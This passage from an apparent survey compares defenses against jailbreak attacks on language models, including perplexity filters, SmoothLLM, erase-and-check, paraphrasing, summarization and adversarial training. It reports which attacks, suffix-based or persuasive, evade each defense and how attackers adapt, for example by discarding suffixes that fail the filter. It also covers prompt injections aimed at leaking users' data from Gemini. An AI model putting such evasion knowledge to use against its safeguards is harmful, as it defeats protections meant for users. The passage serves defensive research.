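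In a further test, the attacker adapted simply by discarding every candidate suffix that failed the filter and continuing the random search with the rest. This worked even against a filter that used Llama 2's own perplexity, computed over windows of text, with a threshold that would pass 99.9% of ordinary prompts. The results gave no reason to prefer the neural network's perplexity to n-gram counts as a defense.

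Filtering still stops attackers who copy a standard GCG suffix, and it makes attacks harder for those who search for their own prompts. In one of the study's comparisons, it reduced the success rate from 90% to 62% and increased the computation the attack needed. Stricter thresholds reduce the success rate further, but they also reject more harmless prompts.

### Fluent attacks

The filter often has no measurable effect on prompts written by another model. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) applied a GPT-2 filter to four such attacks on Qwen2.5 7B, an open model, and allowed each attack ten queries per request. The threshold was again the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request. Success rates were the same with and without the filter: 57% of requests for PAIR, 76% for TAP, 45% for AutoDAN-Turbo (which collects attack strategies as it goes), and 86% for the paper's own method. A trained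 harm classifier substantially cut all four rates on the same prompts, so the prompts could be detected, but not by how improbable their wording was.

Adding prompt length to a perplexity filter, as Alon and Kamfonas proposed, makes little difference against fluent attacks. *PAPILLON* (2024) tested their classifier against its own attack, which automatically generates coherent prompts. The attack's success rate fell by less than 10% in nearly all cases.

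*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) pooled the final prompts from GCG and three attacks that produce readable text, scored them all with Qwen2.5 7B, and removed the 20% with the highest perplexity instead of using a fixed threshold. Almost all the removed prompts came from GCG. Only 213 GCG prompts remained, 61 of them successful, while at least 1,038 prompts remained from each of the other attacks, with between 413 and 444 successful per attack.

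These tests all used software-generated attacks. Pratap and colleagues instead used 100 jailbreaks from public sources, all of which met their definition of "semantic". Across 3,000 records at five thresholds, the filter flagged none of them, and 346 successful jailbreaks passed through. The records are not independent trials, because they repeat the same 100 prompts across six models and the different thresholds. Lowering the threshold further would have blocked harmless prompts first, because the jailbreaks had lower perplexity than the harmless prompts, the reverse of the usual order.

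*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, tests the same filter on gibberish and fluent attacks. The attacks are prompt injections in emails and calendar entries that try to make Gemini send out a user's private data. They are not jailbreaks, because the user is the victim and the request need not be harmful in itself. The comparison is still useful because one of the three attacks, Beam Search, adds a suffix of random-looking tokens, while the other two, TAP and Actor Critic, write natural language.

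The team set the threshold so that the filter would flag 1% of harmless emails. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the filter detected 69% of the Beam Search attacks and none of the TAP or Actor Critic attacks. Without a defense, each of the three attacks succeeded at least 88% of the time. On Gemini 2.0, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time with the filter in place, even though the attackers had prepared their text without taking the filter into account.

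None of these experiments tested PAP, but there is little reason to expect a different result. A persuasive rewrite does not need improbable tokens, so a perplexity filter has nothing to detect unless the writing is odd in some other way.

### False alarms

Harmless text can also be improbable. Jain and colleagues ran their filters on ordinary instructions and found that the whole-prompt filter flagged about 6% of them and the windowed filter about 9%. The windowed filter's rate varied from 2% to 16% depending on the scoring model. They judged losing roughly one in ten harmless requests "untenable" for a filter that blocks what it flags.

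In Alon and Kamfonas's data, high scores came from single words and short phrases, especially those containing program code, mathematical expressions, misspellings, unusual symbols or languages other than English. Some one-word replies, such as "ok" or "continue", make sense only with the preceding conversation, which the filter did not receive. Shi and colleagues add web addresses to the list and doubt that one threshold and one window length can suit every topic.

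A single typing error can make a perplexity filter reject a harmless sentence. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) measured the GPT-2 perplexity of "This film is good" at 137. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning and raises the score to 237, but misspelling "good" as "goodd" keeps the meaning and raises the score to 1,045, which would fail a threshold of 1,000.

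The language of a prompt causes larger and less predictable errors. The n-gram filter rejected 69% of Finnish prompts, 29% of German ones and no Chinese ones. Similarity to English can't explain that order, since German is much closer to English than Chinese is. One possible cause is how the tokenizer splits each language, because pieces that regularly follow one another score low whatever they mean. A defender who tuned the filter on English alone could block most Finnish prompts without noticing.

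How many false alarms a service can accept depends on its traffic. At a false alarm rate of 1%, which Shi and colleagues call high, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would flag 10,000 of them. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports the same difficulty with BEAST. In a test on 21 inputs, the attack raised the highest window score in only two, while the scores of the inputs themselves varied widely. The paper concludes that perplexity could help alongside other defenses but is impractical alone.

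Jain and colleagues suggest a milder use of the filter, in which a high score sends the prompt to another defense, such as paraphrasing, instead of blocking it. A false alarm then only delays a harmless user or slightly alters their question. This makes a stricter threshold more practical, which helps against suffixes of moderate perplexity. The approach doesn't help against persuasive prompts, because they would seldom reach the second defense.

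### Detectors built for suffixes

Some newer defenses look for the suffix itself. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* scores each token separately, comparing its probability under a language model with its probability under random choice. Gibberish tokens usually appear next to one another, so the detector treats an unbroken run of improbable tokens as more suspicious than an isolated rare word. It can also mark where the suffix lies.

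*Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) replaces perplexity with a trained classifier. One small model splits the prompt into roughly sentence-length pieces. A second, a version of the language model BERT, labels each piece as ordinary or adversarial, and the system deletes the adversarial ones. This should leave only the bare request, which the defended model can refuse. For training, Khachaturov and Mullins attached about 419,000 known suffixes to harmless instructions. The suffixes came from GCG and from AmpleGCG, a model that other researchers had trained to write similar suffixes.

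In the tests, an attack counted as successful if any of 20 suffixes worked. The system reduced the success rate from 81% to 2% on Llama 2 and from 92% to 17% on GPT-3.5. Attackers can defeat ordinary perplexity filters by repeating the request or the suffix until the text becomes predictable. The system also helped against this trick, reducing the success rates of two such attacks on GPT-3.5 from about 80% to below 20%. It usually impaired harmless use only slightly, but Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy dropped by about 5% on one reasoning test.

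The test suffixes came from the same family of generators as the training data, so these figures may not hold for suffixes of a new style. The system also depends on the model it protects. It removed the suffix completely in 76% of cases. In one failure, it deleted the gibberish but left two ordinary words, which were enough to make GPT-3.5 answer.

*Snare* (2026) proposes TrapSuffix, a defense that interferes with the search for suffixes by altering the model so that the attacker's measure of success becomes unreliable. Many suffixes appear to work because the reply contains no refusal phrase, but it is not a real jailbreak. A substantial share of the failed suffixes also carry a recognizable pattern, which lets the defender trace them. The defense could make suffix search take more effort even for an attacker who has learned to pass a perplexity filter.

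Khachaturov and Mullins acknowledge that their system may miss handwritten attacks that have no distinct suffix, and most persuasive prompts also lack one. TrapSuffix would not hinder the basic version of PAP, which does not search against the target model.

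## Changing or rewriting the prompt before the model answers

A defense can also alter a prompt instead of blocking it. The model answers the altered version, so the system doesn't have to recognize an attack first. This works if the alteration destroys something the attack depends on but leaves a legitimate request understandable. A gibberish suffix depends on its exact characters and tokens, which small alterations destroy. A persuasive prompt works through its meaning, so it should survive any alteration that the model can still understand it through.

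### Random changes and a majority vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that GCG suffixes are brittle. With some kinds of random change, altering 10% of a suffix's characters cut its success rate to below 1%. Their defense, also called SmoothLLM, adds such changes to every prompt:

1. The system makes several copies of the prompt.
2. In each copy, it changes a set percentage of the characters at random. It can insert new characters, replace scattered ones or replace a consecutive block. It treats the whole prompt this way because it doesn't know where a suffix might be.
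3. The model answers every copy, and a judge labels each reply as a jailbreak or not.
4. The labels are put to a majority vote, and the user receives a randomly chosen reply from the winning side.

If most of the replies are harmful, the user therefore receives a harmful one. Let α be the probability that the random changes break the attack in any one copy. If the copies are independent, the probability that at least half of *N* copies are safe is

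$$P(\text{safe}) = \sum_{N/2\,\le\,k\,\le\,N} \frac{N!}{k!\,(N-k)!}\,(1-\alpha)^{N-k}\,\alpha^{k}$$

With nine copies, the formula gives these results:

| Chance that the changes break the attack in one copy | Chance that the majority is safe |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 90.1% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 9.9% |
| 10% | 0.09% |

Taking a vote across altered copies makes the more common outcome even more likely. This raises protection against a brittle suffix from fairly reliable to almost complete. But if an attack usually survives the changes, the vote protects less well than a single altered copy, which would still produce a safe answer one time in ten.

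Suffix attacks fall near the top of the table. The average attack prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix, so changing 10% of the prompt alters about nine characters of the suffix. The same change fills a persuasive paragraph with typos, but a capable model can still follow it.

When Robey and colleagues replaced scattered characters in more than six copies of each prompt, GCG's success rate fell from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. PAIR's success rate only halved on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it fell by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. The changes may only have made PAIR's prompts less closely tailored to their target models.

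SmoothLLM requires the model to answer every altered copy of a prompt, and the alterations make harmless prompts harder to read. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Heavier changes sometimes led the model to reply that the question was a series of unrelated words. A judge that looks for refusal phrases counts that reply as a jailbreak.

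*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) also smooths over several copies of the prompt, but it rewrites each copy in a way that preserves meaning instead of changing characters at random. It reports a better balance between robustness and usefulness than competing defenses in tests on three models and three attacks. Such rewrites can break an attack that relies on particular wording, but an argument should survive them, as it survives typing errors, because its meaning is preserved.

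### Deleting tokens to uncover the request

Erase-and-check, which Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) describe in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, relies on a different property of suffix attacks, which is that the harmful request sits intact before the suffix. The system deletes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit of *d* tokens. A safety filter checks the full prompt and every shortened version, and the system blocks the prompt if the filter labels any of them harmful.

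If the attacker appended no more than *d* tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original request. So if the filter catches a request on its own, the defense also catches it with a suffix of up to *d* tokens, however the attacker found the suffix. Kumar and colleagues could therefore calculate a minimum detection rate without running any attacks. On AdvBench requests, it was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a small classifier that they had trained for the task. With a limit of 20 tokens, Llama 2 passed 97% of safe prompts and DistilBERT passed 98%.

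The guarantee covers any suffix that is short enough, whether it is gibberish or readable like the ones Zhu's AutoDAN writes, so here robustness carries over from gibberish to one kind of fluent attack. It doesn't cover a persuasive rewrite, because the plain request no longer appears in the text and deleting text from the end can't restore it. The filter may still recognize the rewritten request as harmful, but that depends on the filter, not the deletions.

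The number of checks grows quickly as the filter covers more forms of attack. It makes 21 checks for a suffix of up to 20 tokens, and about 2,000 if the added block could be anywhere in a 100-token prompt. If the added tokens could be scattered, allowing for three of them takes more than 160,000 checks. A faster version checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts and still detects more than 90% of GCG attacks, but it loses the guarantee.

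### Splitting tokens and rewording

Retokenization changes how the text divides into tokens without changing any characters. A tokenizer builds long tokens by merging short pieces, and the defense skips some of these merges at random, so "studying" might become "study" and "ing". This breaks the exact token sequence that GCG's search produced. When Jain and colleagues skipped 40% of the merges, GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco. On Falcon, a third open model, it rose from 70% to 78%.

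Retokenization can also weaken a model's ordinary refusals. When no attack was used, it raised the share of harmful requests that Vicuna answered from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to refuse requests only when they were tokenized normally, which would be a case of the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues describe.

Paraphrasing replaces the whole string. A second model restates the prompt in its own words, and because it has no sensible way to restate gibberish, it usually leaves the suffix out. Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase GCG prompts for three models:

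| Model | GCG | GCG after paraphrasing | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing lowered the attack's success rate to almost exactly that of the plain request. It can therefore do little to protect a model like Alpaca, which answers most harmful requests even without an attack. Alpaca's rate was slightly below that of the plain requests because GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt. On harmless instructions, paraphrasing lowered answer quality by roughly 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco.

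### Persuasive prompts against these defenses

Zeng and colleagues tested most of these methods on PAP, using 50 requests from AdvBench. For each request, the attack cycled through all 40 persuasion techniques up to ten times, for a maximum of 400 prompts, and succeeded if any one of them worked. The target models date from 2023, so the figures are useful as a historical comparison but not as a guide to current products.

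The team also built three defenses against persuasion. The first adds a system prompt (a developer's instruction that precedes the conversation) telling the model that it is not easily persuaded and knows right from wrong. The second has GPT-4 reduce the prompt to its core question before the target model receives it. The third does the same with a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5. Its training data paired 50 persuasive prompts with the plain requests behind them, and included 50 harmless instructions to keep the model from treating harmless prompts as harmful.

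The table gives PAP's success rate under each defense. The last column gives GPT-4's score out of ten on MT-bench, a test of general helpfulness, for the defenses where the team measured it.

| Defense | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Helpfulness of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| SmoothLLM, inserted characters | 92% | 88% | 86% | – |
| SmoothLLM, replaced characters | 92% | 76% | 80% | – |
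| SmoothLLM, replaced block | 92% | 86% | 84% | – |
| Random deletion of tokens | 82% | 84% | 80% | – |
| Retokenization | 24% | 62% | 76% | 8.75 |
| Paraphrase | 34% | 58% | 60% | 7.99 |
| System prompt against persuasion | 30% | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |
| Summary by GPT-4 | 22% | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
| Summary by fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

SmoothLLM had almost no effect, even though the team used ten copies and changed up to 20% of the characters. With 50 requests, the margin of error on these differences is about 13 points, and only one of SmoothLLM's nine results exceeds it, the 18-point drop on GPT-3.5. The voting formula predicts little effect against an attack that survives the changes in most copies.

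Paraphrasing did better but still left most requests to GPT-4 open to attack. In one example from Zeng and colleagues, the paraphraser swapped in synonyms but kept the emotional appeal and the request. Retokenization had a surprisingly large effect on Llama 2, given that it removes no meaning. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the GPT models are better at understanding altered text. If so, part of the protection on Llama 2 came from confusing the model, and that part would shrink as models improve.

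Summarization, by contrast, removes the persuasive argument and leaves something close to the plain request, which the target model already refuses. The fine-tuned summarizer reduced the attack's success rate to 2–4%, but it had an advantage because its training examples came from the same pool that Zeng and colleagues had used to train the attack's rewriting model. When GPT-4 wrote the summaries without such training, the attack still succeeded on 22–46% of requests.

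The fine-tuned summarizer also worked on role-play templates, which were not in its training data. Combining 77 templates with the 50 requests produced 3,850 attacks on Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Without a defense, 376 succeeded, and with the summarizer none did. Another 23,100 attacks used automatically varied templates. Of these, 893 succeeded without a defense and none succeeded with the summarizer. This is good evidence that the defense transfers from one kind of fluent attack to another.

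Summarization makes answers to honest users much less helpful, because it can remove details that matter to the answer. The fine-tuned summarizer lowered GPT-4's helpfulness score from 8.97 to 6.65 and Claude 2's from 8.10 to 6.03. The system prompt lowered GPT-4's score by only 0.12 points.

### Persuasion defenses against suffixes

Zeng and colleagues then tried their three defenses on GCG:

| Defense | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
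|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 86% | 0% |
| System prompt against persuasion | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Summary by GPT-4 | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Summary by fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 2% | 8% | 0% |

This result suggests that robustness to persuasion transfers to gibberish, though most of the evidence comes from GPT-3.5. GCG never succeeded on GPT-4, so no defense could have lowered its success rate there, and on Llama 2 it had succeeded on only eight of the 50 requests. Zeng and colleagues took the result as a sign that suffixes may themselves be a form of persuasion.

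GCG can't search on a closed model like GPT-3.5, so the team reused three suffixes optimized on Vicuna and a Llama chat model. A transferred suffix can stop working for many reasons, including a change in the text around it. The experiment had no control with a neutral system prompt of similar length, so we can't tell whether the instruction about persuasion mattered or whether any additional text would have had the same effect.

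The two summarizers provide a partial control. Fine-tuning the summarizer on persuasive prompts cut PAP's success on GPT-3.5 from 42% to 4%, but GCG's stayed at 8%, so the training had no visible effect on suffixes. A simpler explanation for why summarizing stops suffixes is that any summary leaves out gibberish, as a paraphrase does. The defense stops both attacks because it discards everything except the request, and it would do so even if suffixes and arguments affected the model in entirely different ways.

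PAIR gives somewhat better evidence of transfer, because the team could run it on all three models and it succeeded on each. On GPT-4, its success rate fell from 54% to 14% with the system prompt and to 6% with the fine-tuned summarizer. No attack in either direction was adapted to the defenses, so all these reductions are upper limits on the protection.

### Recent tests of rewriting and reminders

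A self-reminder is a more general version of the system prompt against persuasion. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) uses a version that places one short instruction before the user's request and another after it, both telling the model to be responsible and avoid harmful content. This adds competing instructions while leaving the attack intact, and could in principle work against both suffixes and arguments.

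Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared self-reminders with the older methods on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024. They ran nine attacks on AdvBench requests and checked the automatic judge's decisions by hand. To measure over-refusal, they used the harmless prompts in XSTest, which sound dangerous but aren't. The table shows results for four of the attacks, the share of harmless prompts refused, and a combined score for the quality of answers to the harmless prompts.

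| Defense | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP | Harmless prompts refused | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 76% | 22% | 40% | 8% | 76% |
| SmoothLLM | 2% | 48% | 20% | 26% | 10% | 67% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 46% | 28% | 44% | 47% | 56% |
| Self-reminder | 0% | 20% | 6% | 6% | 22% | 75% |
| Paraphrase | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 47% |

GCG failed even without a defense, so the comparison can't show transfer in either direction. SmoothLLM and erase-and-check were both designed around suffixes, but this suffix attack no longer works on the model, while the readable attacks still do. Neither defense clearly reduced PAIR's success rate. SmoothLLM did cut the success rate of DeepInception, a readable attack that hides a request inside nested fiction, from 42% to 6%. A fluent attack can therefore be brittle too, perhaps because a long fictional setup depends on the model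 following each of its instructions.

Paraphrasing stopped nearly all the readable attacks, a much better result than Zeng and colleagues had against PAP. But Mia and colleagues did not test PAP, and they used different models and judges. The drop in answer quality from 76% to 47% also suggests that the paraphraser was losing much of what prompts said, which can make an attack fail as easily as a harmless question. On the harmful part of XSTest, which contains plain requests with no jailbreak, paraphrasing raised the share of harmful answers from 2.5% to 6.5%, and SmoothLLM raised it to 8%.

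Erase-and-check refuses some harmless prompts because deleting words can make them look harmful. If a user asks how to kill a frozen computer program, deleting the last few words leaves a question about how to kill. How often it refuses harmless prompts depends heavily on the model. On Qwen3.5 4B, a newer and smaller model, it refused only 2.8% of them, compared with 2.4% without a defense. SmoothLLM's main drawback on that model was speed, since a reply took about 11 times as long.

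The self-reminder came closest to a good compromise. It greatly reduced the success of AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP with almost no loss of answer quality. But it raised refusals of harmless prompts from 8% to 22% on Llama 3.1, compared with 2.4% to 4.8% on Qwen3.5. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* also found that self-reminders could make Llama overcautious on XSTest. Some of the reminder's success on Llama may therefore reflect a general reluctance to answer.

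A smaller test gives similar results for reminders and mixed ones for paraphrasing. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) used ten role-play prompts and ten requests disguised by encodings or altered spelling. With a self-reminder, the number of successful attacks fell from ten to two on Mistral 7B and from nine to one on Llama 3.1 8B. Paraphrasing also reduced the number to one on Llama, but on Mistral it rose from ten to twelve, a difference small enough to be chance. Each model did its own paraphrasing, so when a model was easy to jailbreak, that same model rewrote the attack.

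The judge in that test looked for refusal phrases and missed refusals that contained curly apostrophes. Across the study's larger set of attacks, it measured a 40.8% attack success rate against Llama 3.1, while a judge that assessed the content of replies measured 18.4%. The size of the reductions is therefore uncertain. Niloy and Rahaman did not test gibberish suffixes or measure how often the self-reminder made the models refuse harmless requests.

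## Adversarial training on one kind of attack text

Adversarial training changes the model, unlike filtering or rewriting prompts. Developers generate attack prompts and train the model to refuse them. They can train on gibberish suffixes alone or persuasive prompts alone, then test the model on both to measure directly whether robustness to one kind of attack transfers to the other.

### The training objective

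Adversarial training became established on image classifiers. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, start from its general form, which in slightly adapted notation is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\hat{x}\in\mathcal{N}(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\hat{x}),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is a harmful request, *y* is the reply the developers want, and the loss 𝓛 is high when the model *f*<sub>θ</sub> fails to give that reply. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who picks the version of the request with the highest loss from a permitted set 𝒩(*x*). The outer minimum represents the developer, who adjusts the parameters θ to lower the average loss on those versions.

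For images, 𝒩(*x*) contains copies of the image with small changes to the pixels. For a suffix attack on a language model, it contains the request followed by any string of a given length. For persuasion, it contains rewordings of the request. The formula rewards the model only for resisting prompts in 𝒩(*x*), so if training on suffixes also protects against persuasion, that protection must come from how the model generalizes.

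With language models, the attacker's step usually looks for the prompt that makes a particular harmful opening most likely, as GCG does. Mazeika and colleagues then combine three losses. Let *t* be the harmful opening, *r* a fixed refusal, and (*q*, *a*) an ordinary question and its answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1-p_\theta(t\mid\hat{x})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log p_\theta(r\mid\hat{x}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{utility}} = -\log p_\theta(a\mid q)$$

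The away loss makes the harmful opening less likely, and the toward loss makes the refusal more likely. If the model gives the harmful opening a probability of 0.6 and the refusal 0.1, the away loss is 0.92 and the toward loss is 2.30. If training changes the probabilities to 0.01 and 0.9, the losses fall to 0.01 and 0.11.

A model could achieve the same reduction by refusing every prompt, including harmless ones. The utility loss counters this by rewarding ordinary answers to ordinary questions. How well this works depends on how closely those questions resemble what users ask.

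### R2D2: training on suffixes

Jain and colleagues had tried adversarial training on a fixed set of harmful prompts in 2023, with poor results. Mazeika and colleagues instead kept updating the attacks while the model trained. They called their method Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) and published it with HarmBench. It works as follows:

1. The developers fill a pool with 180 test cases, each consisting of an attack prompt and the harmful opening it is meant to produce.
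2. At each training step, the program draws eight test cases and runs five steps of GCG on each, against the model as it currently stands.
3. It adds up the away and toward losses on those eight prompts and the utility loss on ordinary chat data, and updates the model to lower the total.
4. Every 50 updates, it resets 20% of the pool to keep the suffixes varied.

The pool saves a great deal of computation. GCG needs about 20 minutes on one high-end GPU to build a single suffix for a model of this size. Building new suffixes for all 500 updates would have taken 4,000 searches, or more than 1,300 GPU hours. R2D2 took 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU hours.

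The team started from the base version of Mistral 7B and used the same training code as Zephyr 7B, a chat model built on the same base. Zephyr is therefore the natural undefended comparison. Its developers trained it to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests, so it answers most of them even without an attack. These are the success rates on HarmBench's 400 text behaviors:

| Attack | Zephyr | R2D2 |
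|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoDAN (the genetic version) | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| Handwritten templates | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| PAP, average over five prompts | 32.9% | 24.3% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% |

GCG scored low even though it searched for new suffixes against the trained model. Some robustness also transferred to fluent text, since AutoDAN and handwritten templates lost most of their success. But PAIR fell by only 11 points, and TAP's drop of 6 points is within the margin of error. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that the improvement was smallest for attacks unlike GCG, and suggested that developers may need to train on several kinds of attack to get robustness that generalizes.

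An average over all attacks hides this. R2D2 had the third-lowest average attack success rate among the open models in the study, but seven of the sixteen text attacks tested were searches for token strings, the kind of attack it was trained against.

R2D2 may have learned to refuse the familiar wording of a request, whatever text surrounds it. Templates and suffixes leave that wording intact, while PAIR, TAP and PAP change it. This can't fully explain the pattern, because the success rate of another attack in the study, in which a model writes a prompt for each behavior without any search, fell from 60% to 7%.

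Gibberish also apparently made R2D2 more likely to refuse. On HarmBench's 100 contextual behaviors, which come with background material such as a profile of a person, R2D2 answered 48% of the plain requests, 21% when GCG had added a suffix, and none when the suffix came from other models. For Zephyr, all three rates were between 82% and 90%. If a model has learned to treat gibberish as a reason to refuse, that does not help it against attacks written in fluent prose.

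### Suffix training and persuasion training compared

*MIXAT* (2025) runs the same attacks on R2D2 and on PAP-AT, a model trained on persuasive prompts. To make those prompts, a language model reworded harmful requests using techniques drawn at random from PAP's 40. Training pushed PAP-AT toward a short fixed refusal of each reworded request, with the same three kinds of loss as above. It used randomly chosen rewordings in place of the inner maximum.

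The tests used the first 40 behaviors in HarmBench's test set, leaving out copyright cases. The attacks were run with HarmBench's code. GCG had 500 search steps, and PAP tried ten persuasion techniques per behavior. All of PAP's reported rates are whole fortieths, which implies that a behavior counted as broken if any of the ten prompts worked. This would explain why PAP scored so much higher here than in HarmBench's own results, which averaged over prompts. The last row gives the share of behaviors that at least one attack obtained:

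| Attack | Zephyr | R2D2 (suffixes) | PAP-AT (persuasion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 85% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| GCG | 85% | 0% | 55% |
| PAP | 87.5% | 65% | 2.5% |
| TAP | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| PAIR | 97.5% | 7.5% | 15% |
| AutoDAN (the genetic version) | 90% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Handwritten templates | 100% | 45% | 57.5% |
| At least one | 100% | 77.5% | 77.5% |

Each kind of training nearly eliminated the attack it was trained on but left the other working on more than half of the behaviors. Suffix training cut PAP's success by 22.5 points, or about a quarter, and persuasion training cut GCG's by 30 points, or about a third. With 40 behaviors, the margins of error on these drops are 18 and 19 points, so the PAP drop barely exceeds its margin, while the GCG drop is less likely to be due to chance.

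On average, the six attacks succeed about 23% of the time against each defended model, compared with 91% against undefended Zephyr. But an attacker can choose the method, and one who tried all six would still have obtained 31 of the 40 behaviors from either defended model.

R2D2 and PAP-AT differ in more than the attack text used to train them. R2D2, the model Mazeika and colleagues released, was trained from the base model. PAP-AT started from the finished Zephyr, and its training changed only a small set of added weights. Their results therefore can't show that suffixes and persuasion are equally good training material. But the contrast between GCG and PAP within each model is so large that these differences are unlikely to explain it.

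PAP-AT shows the same side effect as R2D2. One plain request succeeded on 17.5% of behaviors, but ten persuasive versions succeeded on only 2.5%. PAP-AT was trained on persuasive prompts without any plain harmful requests, and it became more likely to refuse a persuasive request than a plain one. That may help explain its weakness against GCG and handwritten templates, which both contain the plain request. But AutoDAN also contains the plain request, and PAP-AT resisted it well.

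### Persuasion training on models that already refuse

Zephyr is an unusual test case because it had so little refusal training. When PAP-AT training reduced its answers to plain requests from 85% to 17.5%, it was teaching the model to refuse at all. GCG's success could have fallen for that reason alone, without any transfer specific to persuasion. *MIXAT* gives results for five more models, which help to separate the two explanations:

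| Model | Plain request before training | PAP, before and after | GCG, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 85% | 87.5% → 2.5% | 85% → 55% |
| Mistral-7B | 80% | 77.5% → 10% | 80% → 50% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 30% | 67.5% → 5% | 57.5% → 55% |
| Llama3-8B | 25% | 45% → 2.5% | 47.5% → 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 57.5% → 10% | 70% → 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10% | 60% → 35% | 70% → 80% |

GCG's success rate fell by 30 points on each of the two models that had answered most plain requests. On the four that already refused most of them, it rose or hardly changed, and the average went from 61% to 64%. Each of those four changes could be due to chance. Training on persuasion still worked against PAP itself on these models, though less well on Qwen2.5-32B.

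The results suggest that persuasion training gives an unprotected model a basic tendency to refuse, which also helps against suffixes. Once a model has that tendency, more persuasion training adds protection against persuasion only. Most released chat models have had refusal training, so the four models in the lower rows better indicate what a developer could expect. These studies tested R2D2's suffix training on only one model, so they don't allow a similar comparison. Its effect on PAP could also come mostly from basic refusal training.

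### From persuasion to other fluent attacks

Persuasion training transferred much better to other readable attacks than to suffixes, but unevenly:

| Model | TAP, before and after | PAIR, before and after | Handwritten templates, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 85% → 5% | 97.5% → 15% | 100% → 57.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 90% → 50% | 95% → 65% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 55% → 12.5% | 77.5% → 22.5% | 100% → 35% |
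| Llama3-8B | 47.5% → 15% | 67.5% → 22.5% | 82.5% → 40% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% → 27.5% | 82.5% → 50% | 100% → 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 87.5% → 80% | 97.5% → 92.5% | 100% → 100% |

The success rates of TAP and PAIR fell by more than half on Zephyr and both Llama models. One would expect this transfer because PAIR's prompts use some of the same appeals as PAP's. Both attacks also search against the trained model, so they could find weaknesses that its training had missed.

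Results were less consistent for handwritten templates, whose success rate fell to 2.5% on Qwen2.5-14B but stayed at 100% on Mistral and the larger Qwen model. Role-play templates are fluent but contain little argument, so training on arguments doesn't necessarily protect against them.

Qwen2.5-32B is the clearest failure. After persuasion training, TAP and PAIR were almost as successful as before, and AutoDAN's success rate rose from 17.5% to 55%. The model also answered more plain harmful requests, up from 10% to 17.5%, though a change of three behaviors out of 40 could be chance. The same training recipe evidently doesn't suit every model, and its weak effect on PAP suggests that this model had not learned to resist persuasive prompts well.

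### Conflicting results for R2D2

R2D2's scores of 7.5% for PAIR and 15% for TAP would suggest that training on gibberish protects well against these two fluent attacks. Other measurements contradict this. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tested R2D2 as a rival to their own defense, which disrupts a model's internal states when it begins to produce harmful content. They measured 59.9% for PAIR and 68.7% for TAP-Transfer, a version of TAP that reuses prompts found on GPT-4. These are the main results side by side:

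| Study | Test requests | PAIR | TAP | TAP-Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 200 standard HarmBench behaviors | 57.5% | 76.5% | 66.8% |
| Zou, Phan and colleagues | HarmBench behaviors | 59.9% | – | 68.7% |
| *MIXAT* | 40 HarmBench behaviors | 7.5% | 15% | – |
| *MIXAT* | 40 harmful requests from XSTest | 87.5% | 62.5% | – |

The choice of undefended model can't explain the disagreement, because the scores in the table are all for R2D2 itself. Zou, Phan and colleagues compared R2D2 with Mistral 7B Instruct, while *MIXAT* compared it with Zephyr, but this affects only the size of the reduction.

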